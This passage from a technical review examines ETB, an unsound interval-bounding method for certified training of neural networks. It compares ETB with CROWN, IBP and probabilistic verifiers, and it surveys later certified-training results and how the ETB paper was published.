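CROWN is a sound method that falls between IBP and the exact solvers. Like ETB, it replaces ReLUs with linear functions. Alsubaihi and colleagues cite it as related work but consider verifiers of this type too computationally demanding for training networks with more than five hidden layers, and they never compare their intervals with CROWN's. ETB treats an unstable unit in nearly the same way as CROWN but gives up the guarantee that its bounds hold.

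Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU, y, can lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. CROWN bounds the ReLU between two lines. The upper line runs from zero at y = l to u at y = u. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. To get an upper limit on the network's output, CROWN uses the upper line for units with positive output weights and the lower line for units with negative ones. For a lower limit, it swaps them.

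ETB uses the single line y for both limits, and CROWN uses the same line as its lower limit on the ReLU when u is larger than |l|. Because this line never rises above the ReLU, only unstable units with positive output weights can make ETB's upper limit too low, and only those with negative weights can make its lower limit too high.

### The price of soundness

It is easy to work out what a sound version of ETB would look like for a single block, although the paper doesn't do so. The ReLU exceeds y by at most |l|, which happens when y = l. The corrected limits are therefore

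upper limit + Σ aᵢ|lᵢ|, over unstable units with positive output weight aᵢ,

lower limit − Σ |aᵢ||lᵢ|, over unstable units with negative output weight aᵢ.

In the two-unit network from the first section, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), ETB gives [0, 0]. Both output weights are 1 and both lower limits are −1, so the correction raises the upper limit by 2, giving [0, 2], the same interval as IBP. CROWN gives the true range, [0, 1], because its upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, add up to 1 for every x.

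The correction is just as costly in large random networks. Take the case from the second section where the widths can be worked out: a box centred at zero, Gaussian weights, no offsets, and far more inputs than hidden units. With 500 hidden units, the approximate widths are:

| Interval | Width divided by true width | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETB | 1.4 | No |
| Fast-Lin | 7.0 | Yes |
| IBP | 12.6 | Yes |
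| ETB with the correction | 14.0 | Yes |

(Fast-Lin is a close relative of CROWN that gives both lines the slope u/(u + |l|).) In this case the correction alone is as wide as the whole IBP interval, so IBP is better for anyone who needs a guarantee. ETB is by far the closest to the true bounds, but only because its bounds don't have to be guaranteed to hold.

This example is unfavourable to the correction because every hidden unit is unstable. At a small radius most units may be stable, so a corrected ETB could still be narrower than IBP. In deeper networks the correction would also need sound limits for every hidden layer, which ETB's recursion doesn't provide.

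Sound bounds of this kind needn't take much computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how CROWN-IBP, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, gets the bounds for the hidden layers from IBP and uses CROWN's lines only to bound the final output. ETB's variant for convolutional networks also takes its masks from IBP before making a linear pass. The main difference is that CROWN-IBP uses two lines per unstable unit and ETB uses one.

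### Random weights, random inputs and random samples

Alsubaihi and colleagues describe their work as close to probabilistic verification. They mention Webb and colleagues, who estimate the probability that an input violates a desired property, and CLEVER, which estimates the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. Both methods apply to a fixed network, whereas ETB's theorem averages over networks with random weights.

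PROVEN, by Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), bounds the probability that noise added to the input changes a fixed network's answer, assuming the noise follows a known distribution. It builds on worst-case methods such as Fast-Lin and CROWN, so it needs little extra computation. In experiments, it certified perturbations around 1.8 and 3.5 times as large as the worst-case methods could, with at least 99.99% confidence.

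A guarantee against random noise is much weaker than one against an attacker. For a linear function of 784 inputs with random weights, the worst point in the box is about 39 standard deviations from the mean, as calculated earlier, while 99.99% of random points are less than four standard deviations above it. A guarantee for 99.99% of random points could therefore cover a radius about ten times as large as the worst-case one, and an attacker could still find a harmful perturbation well inside that radius.

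Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli present PT-LiRPA in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research). The method samples inputs to estimate the ranges of the hidden units and uses these narrower ranges to tighten CROWN-style linear bounds. Sampling can miss rare extremes, so the final bounds hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty. Like ETB, PT-LiRPA gives up strict soundness for narrower intervals, but its confidence level applies to the network under test.

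### Do tighter bounds train better?

The KAUST group expected narrower intervals to make training easier and the resulting networks more robust. For sound bounds, later research found something close to the opposite. Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, summarises experiments from *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), a paper by Jovanović and co-authors. They trained networks with several sound methods and measured certified accuracy. One set of results was:

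| Method used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP is the loosest method in the table and gave the highest certified accuracy. Jovanović attributes this to two other properties of the training loss. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights shouldn't make the loss jump. CROWN fails here because its lower line switches abruptly between slopes of 0 and 1 when u equals |l|. The second is sensitivity, which is how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the weights. IBP does well on both, and each tighter method does badly on at least one.

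ETB wasn't part of that study, but it clearly fails the continuity test. Its mask switches a unit on as soon as the unit's upper limit reaches zero, and all the unit's negative values enter the estimate at once. In the ETB paper's own failure example, changing the offsets from −999 to −1,001 turns every hidden unit off, and ETB correctly gives an interval of zero width. When the offsets rise to −1,000, ETB's interval jumps to a width of 20,000n, where n is the number of inputs, although the true output is still constant. IBP's interval widens gradually from that point.

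Such jumps evidently didn't stop the KAUST group's networks from training, perhaps because a single unit usually contributes little. Jovanović's results also concern sound bounds and certified accuracy, whereas the ETB experiments measured only resistance to PGD. Jovanović's results therefore undermine the general premise that tighter bounds are better, but they don't show that ETB training fails.

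Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, offer a complementary explanation of why IBP works. They define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains a network's outputs divided by the width that IBP gives, so a value of 1 means IBP is exact. For the KAUST group's trained MNIST network at ε = 0.01, ETB contained the true range and was about 17 times narrower than IBP, so the network's propagation tightness was roughly 0.06 or less.

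Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises this ratio but training with other bounds doesn't, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Raising the ratio severely restricts the weights. For example, networks whose weight matrices have no negative entries satisfy the condition for exactness, because an input's effects through different units then never cancel. The restriction on the weights helps explain why IBP-trained networks lose accuracy on unperturbed images.

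Because cancellation lowers the ETB loss, networks trained with ETB would probably rely on it more and be harder to certify with IBP. Alsubaihi and colleagues didn't test this.

The evidence against tighter bounds is mixed, though. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned the older methods on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% at ε = 2/255, against 55.99% for IBP, and had higher ordinary accuracy too. At ε = 8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. The best settings for CROWN-IBP kept more of the tighter bound until the end of training at the smaller radius, but moved almost entirely to IBP at the larger one.

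Other researchers also found ways to stop IBP's intervals from exploding without making the bounds tighter. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2021) start training with much smaller random weights and add regularisation to stabilise the early phase. By the earlier estimate of ninefold growth per layer, weights about nine times smaller would keep the intervals' width roughly constant. These changes allowed a much shorter ramp-up of ε. But Kaulen and colleagues found that a gradual transition from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss was still crucial for the best results with IBP, and that longer warm-ups than in earlier papers often helped.

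### Unsound training followed by sound certification

ETB's use of an unsound estimate during training is no longer unusual. A training loss doesn't have to prove anything as long as someone checks the finished network with a sound method. Several of the best recent methods work this way:

- SABR first uses an attack to find a harmful point in the perturbation box. It then runs IBP on a smaller box around that point. The resulting interval can miss outputs from the rest of the perturbation box, but it is much narrower.
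- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of IBP's overestimate.
- MTL-IBP adds the loss on an attacked image to the IBP loss, with weights of 1 − α and α.

MTL-IBP is one of what its developers call expressive losses. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) defines these as losses that vary continuously from pure adversarial training at α = 0 to training on a sound upper bound at α = 1. The loss must stay between these two and never decrease as α grows.

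These methods support part of the KAUST group's reasoning. Training on the full IBP interval does seem to restrict networks too much, and a less pessimistic estimate can improve both ordinary and certified accuracy. But all three keep some IBP in the loss, which ETB training doesn't. Melis and colleagues tested how much this matters for their own method, AD-CERT, which combines an IBP loss with learning from an adversarially trained network. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, they lowered the weight on IBP from 0.05 to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply.

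A comparison of AD-CERT networks with the adversarially trained networks they learned from shows that attack results reveal little about certifiability. The comparison used AutoAttack, a stronger standard test than PGD alone.

| Dataset and ε | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, AD-CERT | Certified accuracy, AD-CERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
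| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the adversarially trained networks, a leading verifier couldn't prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds, so Melis and colleagues list these networks' certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample, but the difference from the AD-CERT networks is large.

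De Palma likewise says that certified training generally makes networks easier to verify but lowers both their ordinary accuracy and their resistance to attacks, compared with adversarial training. MNIST at ε = 0.3 is an exception in the table. PGD accuracy, the measure used in the ETB experiments, therefore tends to favour adversarial training.

### The best certified results in 2026

The table below gives certified accuracy, with ordinary test accuracy in brackets. CC-DIST is De Palma's method, which also learns from an adversarially trained network. SortNet uses a special architecture instead of ReLUs.

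| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 55.99% (69.18%) | 35.35% (50.98%) | 21.60% (32.12%) |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 64.54% (79.87%) | 35.27% (54.18%) | 30.67% (39.75%) |
| CC-DIST | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |
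| SortNet | 56.94% (67.72%) | 40.39% (54.84%) | 18.18% (25.69%) |

At the smaller radii, the newer methods do much better than IBP. At ε = 8/255, the ReLU networks have almost the same certified accuracy, and progress has been slow since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the test images with IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues got 94.00% with plain IBP, slightly more than AD-CERT's 93.98%.

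Kaulen and colleagues treat differences in these tables as significant only when they exceed half a percentage point, because results varied by up to that much between repeated training runs. They also followed the field's common practice of using the test set to choose settings, which inflates the results. When they used separate validation images to choose settings for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

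### Publication and reception

Alsubaihi and colleagues presented the paper at the RobustML workshop of ICLR 2021, a major machine-learning conference. The workshop version has four pages of main text, with the proofs and most of the experiments in appendices. Alsubaihi and colleagues now state in a figure caption that their intervals "are not always supersets to the output polytope", which is the set of outputs the network can produce.

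Other changes make the claims sound stronger. The authors called the assumption that the average true range lies within m standard deviations of the mean "mild" in December 2019 and "trivial" in the workshop version. In December they wrote that ETB networks always had better PGD robustness than ordinarily trained ones, and the workshop version repeats this without saying what the networks are compared with. They also removed the inequality that ran the wrong way in the proof of Theorem 1, but the proof still keeps m fixed while the number of inputs grows.

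No public reviews of the workshop paper have surfaced, nor has any later paper that discusses its bounds in detail. Bibi's dissertation deals with the same type of block, but it is unclear whether it includes the ETB results. Kaulen and colleagues don't cite the ETB paper in their comparison of IBP-based training methods.
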